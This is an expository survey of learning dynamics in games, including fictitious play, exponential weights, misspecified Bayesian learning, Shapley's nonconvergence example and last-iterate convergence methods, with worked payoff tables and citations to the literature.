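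When several players use the algorithm, each player's payoffs depend on the others' choices, and a constant learning rate can again lead them away from a stable outcome. D'Andrea, Gensbittel and Renault (2024), in *Games played by Exponential Weights Algorithms*, show that if players start with a positive probability of playing a strict equilibrium, there is a positive probability that they play it in every period. That probability approaches 1 as they start closer to the equilibrium. They also prove that the probability of playing a strict equilibrium in the next period converges, with probability 1, to either 0 or 1.

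Both limits are possible in the following game, which they use as an example:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Row plays B | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Row plays C | −1, −1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

The only strict equilibrium is (A, A). Suppose both players have a learning rate of 1 and start with equal weights on their three actions. The probability that they play (A, A) in every round is about 0.02. The probability that neither ever plays A is about 0.37, because each round without A lowers A's weight relative to the other actions.

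In that second case, Row earns 1 from both B and C and keeps choosing them with equal probability. Column wants to match Row, so Column's weights shift towards whichever of B or C Row played. The logarithm of the ratio of Column's weights on B and C is a random walk that returns to zero infinitely often, and Column's probabilities never converge. Neither player loses by missing the strict equilibrium, since Row earns 1 in every round instead of 0 and Column earns 0 or 1.

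### A seller whose models of demand are both wrong

A more sophisticated learner might use Bayes' rule to choose among several models of the world. This can fail if none of the models is correct. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) describes an example from Yaw Nyarko (1991) in which a monopolist chooses between two prices and considers two models of demand, both wrong. Nyarko proved that the price never converges.

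A version with simple numbers shows why. Each day a seller offers one item at a price of 1 or 2, and chooses the price with the higher expected revenue that day. The seller is sure that one of two models gives the correct probability of a sale:

| | Price 1 | Price 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steep model | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Flat model | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Truth | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Price 1 has the higher expected revenue under the steep model (0.8 against 0.4), and price 2 has the higher expected revenue under the flat model (0.8 against 0.5). The seller charges 1 when they assign the steep model a probability above 3/7 and charges 2 when that probability is below 3/7.

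The flat model is exactly right at a price of 1, so if the seller charged 1 forever, the evidence for that model would eventually become overwhelming and the seller would switch to 2. The steep model is exactly right at a price of 2, so a seller who charged 2 forever would likewise eventually switch back to 1. The seller therefore switches between the prices infinitely often, even though price 1 is better, with a true expected revenue of 0.5 compared with 0.4 at price 2.

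The share of days at each price does converge. A day at price 1 lowers the log odds of the steep model by 0.223 on average, and a day at price 2 raises them by 0.092. These changes cancel out when the seller charges 1 on about 29% of days. If the share has been higher, the flat model fits the accumulated data better, so the seller charges 2 and the share falls. If it has been lower, the reverse happens. Esponda and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning more generally, showing that beliefs eventually concentrate on the models that best fit the data produced by past actions, so they can approximate the frequencies of actions with a generalised differential equation.

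The 29% share is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. This is a distribution over actions that can be paired with a belief under which every action in use maximises expected payoff. The belief must put weight only on the models that best fit the data those actions produce, meaning the models with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how much less likely the data are, on average, under the model than under the truth. Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo proved earlier that if a learner's action converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium consisting of a single action. The seller has no such equilibrium, which also shows that the price cannot converge.

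Changing the true probabilities of a sale to 0.8 at price 1 and 0.45 at price 2 creates two such equilibria. Charging 1 confirms the steep model, and charging 2 produces data that fit the flat model better. Price 2 now earns more on average, 0.9 against 0.8, but a seller who leans towards the steep model may never discover this.

The worse equilibrium is stable enough that a seller who starts out confident in the steep model will probably never leave it. At price 1, a sale multiplies the odds of the flat model by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and a day without a sale multiplies them by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Since 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1, the odds stay the same on average. A positive quantity with this property has a probability of at most 1/K of ever growing by a factor of K. A seller who initially gives the steep model a probability of 0.9 switches price only if the odds of the flat model grow twelvefold,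 from 1/9 to 4/3, so the seller charges 1 forever with a probability of at least 11/12. If the initial probability is 0.99, the seller does so with a probability of more than 99%. Convergence still isn't certain, because a seller who starts at 0.9 switches to price 2 after three days without a sale.

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, prove a general version of this local result. If an action is the only best choice under every model that best fits the data the action produces, then the learner converges to it from some initial beliefs with probability arbitrarily close to 1. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2023), in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*, compare how accurately different models predict the data to derive conditions under which beliefs converge from nearby starting points or from any starting point.

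The seller's beliefs do converge from every start if one model fits better at both prices. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Neither model is correct, but at either price the evidence favours the steep model on average. Any seller who initially gives that model a positive probability will eventually settle on a price of 1, which is also the better price.

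## A two-player game in which beliefs converge and play does not

The seller's price settles once the seller's beliefs do, but in games beliefs can converge while behaviour keeps changing. Fudenberg and Levine illustrate this with a game they credit to Fudenberg and Kreps, in which two players earn 1 each if their actions differ and nothing if they match:

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
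| Row plays A | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Row plays B | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is the earlier matching game with one player's labels swapped, so the strict equilibria are now (A, B) and (B, A). In the mixed equilibrium, each player still chooses A or B with probability 1/2 and has an expected payoff of 1/2.

### Six rounds without a point

Both players use fictitious play, starting with a weight of 1 on A and √2 on B. Each player's best response is the action the other seems less likely to play.

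| Round | Weights on A and B | Believed probability of A | Both players choose | Payoff each expects | Payoff each earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1.414 | 0.414 | A | 0.586 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 1.414 | 0.586 | B | 0.586 | 0 |
| 3 | 2, 2.414 | 0.453 | A | 0.547 | 0 |
| 4 | 3, 2.414 | 0.554 | B | 0.554 | 0 |
| 5 | 3, 3.414 | 0.468 | A | 0.532 | 0 |
| 6 | 4, 3.414 | 0.540 | B | 0.540 | 0 |

The players start with the same beliefs and see each other take the same action, so their beliefs stay identical and they match in every round. The weight on B is 0.414 larger than the weight on A before each odd round and 0.586 smaller before each even round. Because √2 is irrational, the weights are never equal, so neither player has to break a tie. In round t the weights add up to t + 1.414, so the probability each player assigns to the other choosing A is within 0.293/(t + 1.414) of one half, which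 is less than 0.0003 by round 1,000.

Beliefs therefore converge to the mixed equilibrium, but the players earn 0 forever, even though each expects to earn more than 1/2 in every round. Monderer, Samet and Sela show in *Belief Affirming* that convergence of beliefs does not ensure that the payoffs players expect agree in the long run with the payoffs they have received. If a two-player process has both convergent beliefs and this long-run agreement, average payoffs converge to the equilibrium payoffs.

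The frequencies of individual actions do not reveal the problem. After any even number of rounds, each player has chosen A exactly half the time, but (A, A) and (B, B) each occur in half the rounds and the other two profiles never occur. If the players chose independently with the same frequencies, each profile would have probability 1/4, and they would choose different actions half the time, as they want to. Multiplying individual frequencies gives the joint frequencies only if the players' actions are independent, and here each player's action determines the other's.

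The failure also occurs when the players' initial weights differ. If B is ahead by 0.3 in one player's weights and by 0.8 in the other's, both players choose A, which leaves B behind by 0.7 and 0.2. Both then choose B, which restores the original leads. The same cycle follows whenever both leads are between 0 and 1.

This perfect correlation depends on the payoffs. Fudenberg and Kreps point out that it is exceptional in games with two actions per player, although they conjecture that larger games have examples that survive small changes in payoffs. Suppose Row earns 1.1 instead of 1 at (A, B). Row then prefers A until the weight on A is more than 1.1 times the weight on B. With the original starting weights, the players still match for eleven rounds. Before round 12, the weights on A and B are 7 and 6.414, a ratio of 1.09, so Row plays A while Column plays B. This is a strict equilibrium,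 and they repeat it forever.

Having the players update in turn also solves the problem. According to Berger (2006), George Brown's original version of fictitious play used alternating updates, and later authors made them simultaneous. If Row chooses A first and Column updates on that choice before responding, Column's weights on A and B are 2 and 1.414, so Column plays B. The players choose different actions in the first round and in every round after it.

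### Whether this counts as convergence

Fudenberg and Kreps accept that a mixed equilibrium can be interpreted as a statement about beliefs, so it might seem enough for beliefs to converge. But this requires the players to ignore the pattern in their own results. Fudenberg and Kreps doubt that people who earned nothing round after round would keep believing that their opponent's actions were independent of their own.

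Suppose a third player can bet on whether the other two will match. The third player will estimate the probability of a match as 1/2 by multiplying the individual frequencies, but as 1 by counting joint outcomes. The best action can depend on which method the third player uses, so with three players it is doubtful even that the limiting frequencies form a Nash equilibrium. Fudenberg and Kreps find it unnatural to assume that the third player would overlook the correlation, and then ask why the other two should overlook it.

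The older reply is that the rule was devised as a way to calculate an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine explain that a cycle then does no harm, because the averages give the answer. This works in the example, where one half is an equilibrium probability. The reply defends the rule as an algorithm, but it doesn't help an economist who wants to explain why people's behaviour would come to resemble an equilibrium.

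### Robinson's theorem for zero-sum games

The computational reading has its strongest support in zero-sum games, where whatever one player wins the other loses. Let a(i, j) be the amount that Column pays Row when Row plays i and Column plays j. Every such game has a value v, which is the average payment when both play equilibrium strategies. If x and y are the frequencies with which Row and Column have used their actions, then

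min over j of Σᵢ a(i, j) xᵢ ≤ v ≤ max over i of Σⱼ a(i, j) yⱼ

The left side is the least that Row could earn on average by mixing according to x, and the right side is the most that Row could earn on average against y. The difference between them, the duality gap, is zero exactly when x and y form a Nash equilibrium.

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved Brown's conjecture that under fictitious play both sides converge to v. The frequencies therefore approach the set of equilibria regardless of the initial weights or how players break ties. Her proof covers simultaneous and alternating updates, and she remarks that alternating updates seemed to converge faster in numerical examples.

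The proof uses induction on the size of the game. It assumes that the theorem holds for all smaller games, so for any ε > 0 there is a number of rounds t* after which the gap in every smaller game is below ε/2. The proof then divides play of the full game into blocks of t* rounds and tracks the accumulated gap, which is the gap multiplied by the number of rounds so far. If some action is never a best response during a block, the players are in effect playing a smaller game, so the accumulated gap grows by less than εt*/2. If every action is a best response at some point in the block, the actions' accumulated payoffs must be close together, and the accumulated gap at the end of the block is at most 4at*, where a is the largest payment in the game. Whatever the order of the blocks, the accumulated gap after t rounds is at most about 4at* + εt/2. Dividing by t shows that the gap is below ε once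 t exceeds 8at*/ε.

Convergence can be extremely slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/2). *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) disproved this with a game of ten actions per player in which the gap shrinks no faster than t^(−1/3), although no ties occur after the first round. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructed, for every whole number k ≥ 2, a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks like t^(−1/k). For k = 8, each player has 76 actions, and reducing the gap tenfold takes about 100 million times as many rounds.

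### Approaching a set without settling in it

Robinson's theorem shows that the distance from the frequencies to the set of equilibria goes to zero. The frequencies must therefore converge if there is only one equilibrium, but they might keep moving among equilibria if there are many. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) proves that in some games they always keep moving.

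In Moon's simplest example, Column pays Row 1 if they both choose A or both choose B, and nothing if one chooses A and the other B. Column can also choose C, which costs 1/4 whatever Row does:

| Payment to Row | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Row plays B | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |

If Row plays A with probability p, Column expects to pay p by choosing A, 1 − p by choosing B and 1/4 by choosing C. The most Row can guarantee is 1/4, and any p from 1/4 to 3/4 achieves this. Each of these values of p is an equilibrium strategy for Row, while Column's only equilibrium strategy is C.

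Suppose the players start with no initial weights, and that when actions tie Row chooses A and Column chooses C. Row's frequency of A then swings back and forth:

| After round | 11 | 39 | 123 | 375 | 1,131 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row's frequency of A | 0.182 | 0.769 | 0.244 | 0.752 | 0.249 |

Each swing ends closer to the edge of the equilibrium set, as Robinson's theorem requires, but takes about three times as long as the one before. Column chooses something other than C in only 14 of the first 1,000 rounds, so Column's frequencies do converge.

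By Moon's theorem, Row's frequencies cannot converge to any point if three conditions hold, whatever rule the players use to break ties. First, neither player has a strictly dominated action, meaning one that does worse than some other strategy whatever the opponent plays. Second, Row's equilibrium strategies fill a region of positive size in the space of Row's mixed strategies, and each of them uses all of Row's actions. Third, Row's initial frequencies lie outside the equilibrium set, as they do when there are no initial weights.

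The proof rules out points inside the equilibrium set and points on its boundary in different ways. Inside the set, Column's only best response is C, which gives Row the same payoff from every action, so Row's ranking of actions doesn't change. In the example, if Row is playing B when the frequency of A is 3/4, Row keeps playing B until the frequency falls below 1/4. If the frequency is 3/4 after n rounds, it reaches 1/4 at about round 3n, which explains the tripling.

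If all of Row's actions were tied, Row could alternate between them indefinitely, and this inertia would not prevent convergence. The condition on the starting point excludes this. Moon shows that if Row's frequencies start outside the equilibrium set, they are never inside it when all of Row's actions are tied.

The boundary case follows from counting Column's deviations from C. Suppose Row's frequency of A converged to 1/4. Column would eventually play only A and C, because B loses Column about 3/4 near that point. Each time Column plays A, Row's accumulated payoff from A rises relative to that from B, and no later play reverses this. Row would eventually stop playing B, so the frequency of A could not stay near 1/4.

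With more than two actions, Column's deviations could favour different actions at different times. But no mixture of these deviations can reward all of Row's actions equally, because that mixture would be a second equilibrium strategy for Column. Row's worst-performing action therefore always trails by an amount proportional to the number of deviations so far. Row cannot play that action again until the number of deviations has grown by some fixed proportion, enough to close the gap. If Row's frequencies were converging, however, Row would have to play every action within stretches of time that each add only a small proportion to the number of rounds. The deviations would then eventually outnumber the rounds, which is impossible.

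If payoffs are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, a zero-sum game has a unique equilibrium with probability 1, and the theorem does not apply. Multiple equilibria are more likely when payoffs are whole numbers or follow some other pattern. The case in which Row has three actions and the equilibria form only a line segment is still open. In Moon's simulations of one such game, some runs appeared to settle near the middle of the segment, and others were still drifting after 10,000 rounds.

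A player in fictitious play only needs to know which action would have done best so far, and might reasonably stop learning once their own frequencies have settled. In the games covered by the theorem, such a player would wait forever, and one who gave up early would be left with a strategy that depended on when they stopped. Someone who knows the payoffs can instead use Robinson's two bounds to decide when to stop. After 1,131 rounds of the example, the bounds are 0.2493 and 0.2535, so the current frequencies are already close to an equilibrium even though they are about to start moving again.

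### Learners with no regret

Many learning algorithms come with a guarantee about regret, which is how much more the best single action would have earned on average than the player did, against the same opposing play. An algorithm has no regret if this amount tends to zero or below, whatever the opponents do. Fictitious play has no such guarantee. In the Fudenberg–Kreps example, always choosing A would have earned 1/2 per round against the opponent's actual choices, and each player's regret is 1/2. Players can avoid this regret by using smoothed best responses, which means choosing at random when actions look almost equally good.

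If all players have no regret, the joint frequencies of their actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. Such an equilibrium is a probability distribution over action profiles in which no player could gain by committing in advance to one action while the others follow the distribution. A correlated equilibrium is stricter, because it requires that no player could gain by switching actions even after learning which action the distribution selected for them.

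In the Fudenberg–Kreps game, tossing a coin to choose between (A, B) and (B, A) is a correlated equilibrium and earns each player 1. The players' actual joint frequencies, half (A, A) and half (B, B), are not even a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a weak requirement. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) cites a result that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions.

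In a zero-sum game, Row's regret is the best payoff available against Column's average strategy minus Row's average payoff. Column's regret is its average loss minus the smallest loss available against Row's average strategy. Row's average payoff equals Column's average loss, so these terms cancel and adding the two regrets gives the duality gap of the average strategies. If both regrets go to zero, so does this gap, and the average strategies approach the set of Nash equilibria.

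The strategies in use at each moment can behave quite differently, as matching pennies shows. Row wins 1 from Column if their coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Let x and y be the probabilities with which Row and Column show heads. Under the replicator dynamics, which are the continuous-time version of the exponential weights algorithm,

dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1)

dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1)

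Differentiating shows that the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) stays constant along each path. Its maximum, 1/16, occurs only at the equilibrium, where both probabilities are 1/2, so a path that starts elsewhere never reaches it. If x starts at 0.8 and y at 0.5, the product is 0.04, and both probabilities swing between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, though their averages over time converge to 1/2. The equilibrium is Lyapunov stable but not attracting.

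Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove this much more generally. They consider players who maximise their accumulated payoff minus a penalty that discourages extreme strategies. The replicator dynamics are a special case. Each player's regret shrinks quickly, at a rate of 1/t. But if a zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often.

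The proof tracks the differences between the accumulated payoffs of a player's actions. As these differences evolve, a set of starting points changes shape but keeps its volume, so it cannot shrink to a point. A second quantity, which corresponds to the product in matching pennies, stays constant and keeps the differences bounded. A theorem of Henri Poincaré then implies that almost every path keeps returning close to its starting point.

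In discrete time, exponential weights with a constant learning rate moves the players onto wider cycles. From x = 0.8 and y = 0.5, one step with a learning rate of 0.5 leaves x unchanged and lowers y to 0.354. This reduces the product from 0.040 to 0.037, which corresponds to a wider cycle. *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) describes the algorithm as taking straight steps along a curved path, and cites earlier work showing that it moves towards the boundary, where players put almost all their probability on some actions and almost none on others.

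### Algorithms whose latest strategies converge

Computer scientists call the strategies used in the current round the last iterate, to distinguish them from the average iterate. Several modifications make the last iterate converge in zero-sum games. One of the simplest is optimistic multiplicative weights, which counts the most recent payoff twice. If an action's payoffs in the last two rounds were u(t − 1) and u(t − 2), the player multiplies its weight by

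e^(η(2u(t − 1) − u(t − 2)))

instead of e^(ηu(t − 1)). The extra term u(t − 1) − u(t − 2) makes the player respond to the direction in which payoffs are moving. In matching pennies, this bends each step inwards, so the cycles shrink instead of growing. Earlier researchers had proved that the algorithm's last iterate converges when the equilibrium is unique.

However, convergence can be arbitrarily slow. For any number of rounds, there is a game with two actions per player in which the last iterate is still far from equilibrium. Lazarsfeld and colleagues trace this to equilibria in which some action has a very small probability, because the players then spend many rounds near the boundary, where the inward correction almost vanishes. They prove that the rate of convergence falls exponentially as the smallest equilibrium probability approaches zero, and that no better analysis could remove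 this dependence.

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) surveys other methods. With the extragradient and optimistic gradient methods, the duality gap of the last iterate shrinks like 1/√T after T rounds. Versions that also pull the players back towards a fixed point achieve 1/T. Adding a penalty to the payoffs also makes play converge, but if the penalty is constant, the limit is the equilibrium of a slightly different game. Swenson and colleagues modify fictitious play so that the strategies in each round approach the equilibrium set whenever the frequencies under the ordinary rule would.

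Cai and colleagues propose a more general solution in which each player runs a learning algorithm privately but plays the average of its recommendations so far. The algorithm still requires the payoff each action would have earned against the opponent's latest private recommendation, which the player never faces. In a two-player game, payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, so the player can calculate this payoff. If an action would have earned 0.48 against the opponent's average after nine rounds and 0.50 after ten, it would have earned 10 × 0.50 − 9 × 0.48 = 0.68 against the tenth recommendation.

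Players now use the averages themselves as their strategies, so their play converges as the averages do. With optimistic multiplicative weights, the duality gap shrinks like 1/T in every zero-sum game, even when some equilibrium probabilities are tiny. This rate requires players to see what each action would have earned against the opponent's mixed strategy. If they see only the payoff of the action they took, the guaranteed rate falls to roughly T^(−1/5), so reducing the guaranteed gap tenfold takes about 100,000 times as many rounds.

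## Shapley's game with a stable equilibrium added

In a zero-sum game, fictitious play brings the players' frequencies to the set of equilibria from every start. Shapley's *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) disproved game theorists' conjecture that it does so in every game. The counterexample is a game in which each player has three actions, A, B and C. Row earns 1 for matching Column. Column earns 1 for being one step ahead of Row in the cycle from A to B to C and back to A.

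| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays B | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays C | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3 and expect to earn 1/3.

Shapley thought that a counterexample had to combine coordination with competition. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) later supported this view. It splits the game into a potential part and a harmonic part, where the harmonic part captures the conflict. Fictitious play converges in each part alone but generally does not converge when the two are combined.

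### One lap of the cycle

Under fictitious play, Row copies the action that Column has used most often, and Column plays one step ahead of the action that Row has used most often. Suppose both players start with weights of 0.6 on A, 0.3 on B and 0 on C, so that ties never occur. After 25 rounds they begin a run of (A, A), and the next 353 rounds take them through six profiles:

| Profile | Rounds | Length of run | Who earns 1 | Row's frequencies of A, B and C at the end |
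|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 26–42 | 17 | Row | 0.43, 0.14, 0.43 |
| (A, B) | 43–68 | 26 | Column | 0.65, 0.09, 0.26 |
| (B, B) | 69–107 | 39 | Row | 0.41, 0.42, 0.17 |
| (B, C) | 108–165 | 58 | Column | 0.27, 0.62, 0.11 |
| (C, C) | 166–251 | 86 | Row | 0.18, 0.41, 0.41 |
| (C, A) | 252–378 | 127 | Column | 0.12, 0.27, 0.61 |

In the first of these runs, Row is winning, so it has no reason to change. Column keeps playing A until round 42, when A overtakes C as Row's most frequent action, and then switches to B. Now Column is winning, and Row keeps playing A for 26 rounds until Column's count of B overtakes its count of A. The other switches happen the same way. When (A, A) returns in round 379, it lasts 187 rounds instead of 17.

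The reason for this growth is that each player must outweigh an ever longer past. Row switches from C to A after round 378, as it did after round 25. Both times, Column's counts of A and C had just become almost equal. Between the two switches, Column must therefore have played A and C equally often. It played A for 17 + 127 rounds and C for 58 + 86 rounds, and both sums are 144. In general, if rₙ is the length of the nth run,

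rₙ = rₙ₋₁ + rₙ₋₂ − rₙ₋₅

The ratio of each run's length to the previous run's approaches θ ≈ 1.466, which solves θ³ − θ² = 1. Each lap consists of six runs, so it eventually takes about θ⁶ ≈ 9.9 times as long as the previous lap.

Because the runs grow at this rate, each run makes up about 32% of all play by the time it ends. So it shifts the frequencies by an amount that doesn't shrink, even though the effect of a single round does. Row's frequency of A keeps swinging between about 0.129 and 0.594. The two players' frequencies approach a closed path with six corners, one for each switch, later named the Shapley polygon. When Row switches, its own frequencies are close to 0.594, 0.277 and 0.129 in some order, and Column's are close to 0.406, 0.406 and 0.189.

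Shapley's proof covers a class of payoffs. Suppose that against each action of the opponent, the best response gives a payoff of a, the action one step behind it gives b, and the remaining action gives c, with a > b > c. After a run of (A, A) that lasts r rounds, A leads B by at least (a − c)r in Row's accumulated payoffs. During the run of (A, B) that follows, this lead shrinks by a − b per round, so the run must last at least r(a − c)/(a − b) rounds, which is more than r. With payoffs of 1, 0.2 and 0, for example, each run is at least 25% longer than the one before.

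### What the original game leaves open

The equilibrium of Shapley's game is unstable. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) describes how paths that start near the equilibrium spiral away towards the six-sided cycle. Berger calls the cycle asymptotically stable. The game therefore shows that learning can fail to converge, but not that it can fail when a stable steady state exists, because the game has none.

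A few starting points do lead to the equilibrium frequencies. Suppose Column's weights on Row's actions are 0.6, 0.3 and 0 as before, but Row's weights on Column's actions are 0.3 on A, 0 on B and 0.6 on C. The players then choose (C, B), (B, A), (A, C) and repeat. Their beliefs converge to 1/3 for each action, but both earn 0 in every round, like the players in the Fudenberg–Kreps game. On Shapley's cycle, in each round one of them earns 1, so together they earn more than the combined 2/3 they would expect at equilibrium.

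### A fourth action that pays both players

Giving each player a fourth action, D, produces the missing case. Both players earn 1 if they both choose D, and both earn 0 if only one of them does. This example was devised as an illustration and is not standard in the literature.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
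| Row plays B | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays C | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays D | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

(D, D) is a strict equilibrium because a player who deviates earns 0 instead of 1. It also gives both players the highest payoff in the game.

The equilibrium (D, D) is asymptotically stable under fictitious play. If each player believes that the other will play D with a probability above 1/2, D has an expected payoff above 1/2. Any other action has an expected payoff of at most the probability that the opponent doesn't play D, which is below 1/2. Both players therefore choose D. As with any strict equilibrium, they repeat it in every later round, and each player's belief in D rises towards 1.

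Suppose instead that each player's belief in D is below 1/4, and let w be one player's belief. The probabilities of A, B and C add up to 1 − w, so at least one of them is (1 − w)/3 or more. The best response to that action has an expected payoff of at least (1 − w)/3, which is greater than w because w < 1/4. The expected payoff of D is w, so neither player chooses it. Each player's belief in D then falls, because the total weight grows and the weight on D does not. By induction, neither player ever chooses D.

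From then on, the players choose as they would in Shapley's game, because their choice among A, B and C depends only on the weights on those actions. For example, if both players start with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0 on A, B and C and 0.2 on D, they assign D a probability of 2/11. They go through the runs in the earlier table and never discover that they would each get 1 per round if both played D. On the cycle, their payoffs total 1 per round, half the total at (D, D).

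So a stable equilibrium and a stable cycle can exist in the same game, and neither has a tiny basin of attraction. If each player's initial belief were drawn uniformly from all possible beliefs, both players would put less than 1/4 on D about a third of the time. About 6% of the time, both would consider D the likeliest action and therefore play it forever. If only one of them considers D the likeliest action, the outcome depends on which player switches first.

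Small mistakes rarely move the players from the cycle to the equilibrium. On the cycle, each player's most frequent action has made up at least about 40% of past play. After 1,000 rounds, a player would have to choose D by mistake about 400 times in a row before D looked best to the opponent. The number of mistakes needed grows in proportion to the number of rounds played.

The cycle does not depend on the ties in this game. Suppose the action one step behind the best response among A, B and C pays a small amount such as 0.1 instead of 0. At each profile on the cycle, a player then has at most one profitable deviation, and it leads to the next profile on the cycle. Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that any such closed cycle of profiles is an attractor of the replicator dynamics, and that if it has more than four profiles it is also stable under the continuous-time version of fictitious play.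 The theorem uses only the directions of the players' preferences around the cycle, so it holds whatever the sizes of their payoffs and even if the game has a better equilibrium elsewhere.

### Coordination games that players never solve

In *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, Foster and Young (1996) found a related failure in games where it is always a strict equilibrium for both players to choose the same action. In one of their games, two groups of academics choose among three doctrines, each with two variants. Two extra actions serve only to start the process. Both groups want to agree on the same variant of the same doctrine. From one starting point, they always choose the same doctrine but opposite variants of it.

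Each of these squabbles eventually makes the next doctrine more attractive to both groups, so they move to it and start a new squabble. The first three last 2, 14 and 74 rounds. If tₖ is the length of the kth squabble, then tₖ₊₂ = 6tₖ₊₁ − 5tₖ, so the fourth lasts 374 rounds and each later one is about five times as long as the one before. But if the groups coordinated once by accident, they would coordinate in every later round. Slightly different payoffs would also break the pattern.

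Foster and Young therefore built a more robust example, in which two people in love separately choose places on a merry-go-round. They most want to sit side by side, but places on opposite sides also give them a fairly good view of each other. If the number of positions is odd and at least seven, they can end up chasing each other around the circle forever and never sit together, even though every position offers them a strict equilibrium. Each stage of the chase lasts more than twice as long as the stage two before it.

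### Games where fictitious play does converge

Researchers have proved convergence for several kinds of games besides zero-sum ones. Koichi Miyasawa proved it in 1961 for two-player games with two actions each. Berger later extended this to games where one player has two actions and the other has any number, as long as the payoffs have no special ties. Biggar and Papadimitriou explain that almost every path in these larger games leads to a pure equilibrium or to a cycle of four profiles, like the one in matching pennies.

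In a continuous-time version of fictitious play, the frequencies settle at an equilibrium when play cycles through four profiles. Each lap takes as long as the last, so a single lap becomes a smaller and smaller share of past play. Vijay Krishna and Tomas Sjöström showed that in general the frequencies cannot settle at an equilibrium when play follows a longer cycle in a two-player game. Shapley's cycle has six profiles, and each lap takes almost ten times as long as the previous one.

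Fictitious play also converges if the players always earn the same amount as each other, or if their best responses are the same as in a game where they do. In a dominance-solvable game, repeatedly deleting strictly dominated actions leaves a single profile, and fictitious play converges to it. Fictitious play also converges in games with strategic complementarities and diminishing returns. In these games, each player's actions run from low to high, a higher action by one player makes a higher action more attractive to the other, and each further increase is worth less.

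The four-action game belongs to none of these classes. It has a strict equilibrium that gives both players their highest possible payoff, but the players still have a conflict over the other three actions that they cannot resolve.

Convergence in a class of games can also depend on details of the learning rule. Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, study players who sometimes choose a slightly worse action because of random disturbances to their payoffs. They prove that a mixed equilibrium is stable for every version of this noise only if the game is a rescaled zero-sum game, which is one that becomes zero-sum after changing the units of each player's payoffs and adding amounts that don't affect incentives. Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games*, find that even players with only two actions each can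 cycle or behave chaotically if they adapt quickly and the only equilibrium is mixed.

### Three players matching pennies

Adding a third player can prevent convergence even if each player has only two actions. In a game that James Jordan published in 1993, three players each show heads or tails. The first wants to match the second, the second wants to match the third, and the third wants to differ from the first. Each player earns 1 for succeeding and 0 for failing. The only equilibrium is for each player to toss a fair coin.

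Suppose all three show heads. Only the third player is dissatisfied, and eventually switches to tails. The second player then wants to follow the third, and after that the first wants to follow the second. When all three show tails, the third player wants heads again. This produces a cycle of six profiles:

HHH → HHT → HTT → TTT → TTH → THH → HHH

The third player switches whenever the first player's counts of heads and tails change order. The first player shows the same side for three runs in a row. Its counts are equal after the first of these runs, so the next two build a lead, which a single run of the other side then cancels. Each run is therefore about as long as the previous two combined, as in the Fibonacci sequence, and the ratio of successive run lengths approaches 1.618. Each full lap takes about 18 times as long as the one before. Each player's frequency of heads keeps swinging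 between roughly 0.19 and 0.81 and never settles at 1/2.

Players can do better when play cycles than when it converges to equilibrium. In each round of the cycle, two of the three players succeed, whereas at equilibrium each succeeds only half the time. Biggar and Papadimitriou note that computer scientists later rediscovered this game and showed that, with other payoffs, the cycle can be arbitrarily better for the players than the equilibrium.

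### Players who forget

The frequencies in Shapley's game fail to converge because the players remember every round and each lap must outweigh all the earlier ones. *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2009) studies players who give more weight to recent rounds. The last round has weight 1, the one before it δ, the one before that δ², and so on, with δ below 1. Each new observation then moves beliefs the same fraction, 1 − δ, of the way towards it.

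Beliefs still cycle, but each lap now takes roughly the same number of rounds, so averages over many laps can converge. Benaïm and colleagues prove this for versions of rock–paper–scissors and similar games that have an unstable mixed equilibrium and are played within one large population. As δ approaches 1, average play approaches a point they call the time average of the Shapley polygon (TASP).

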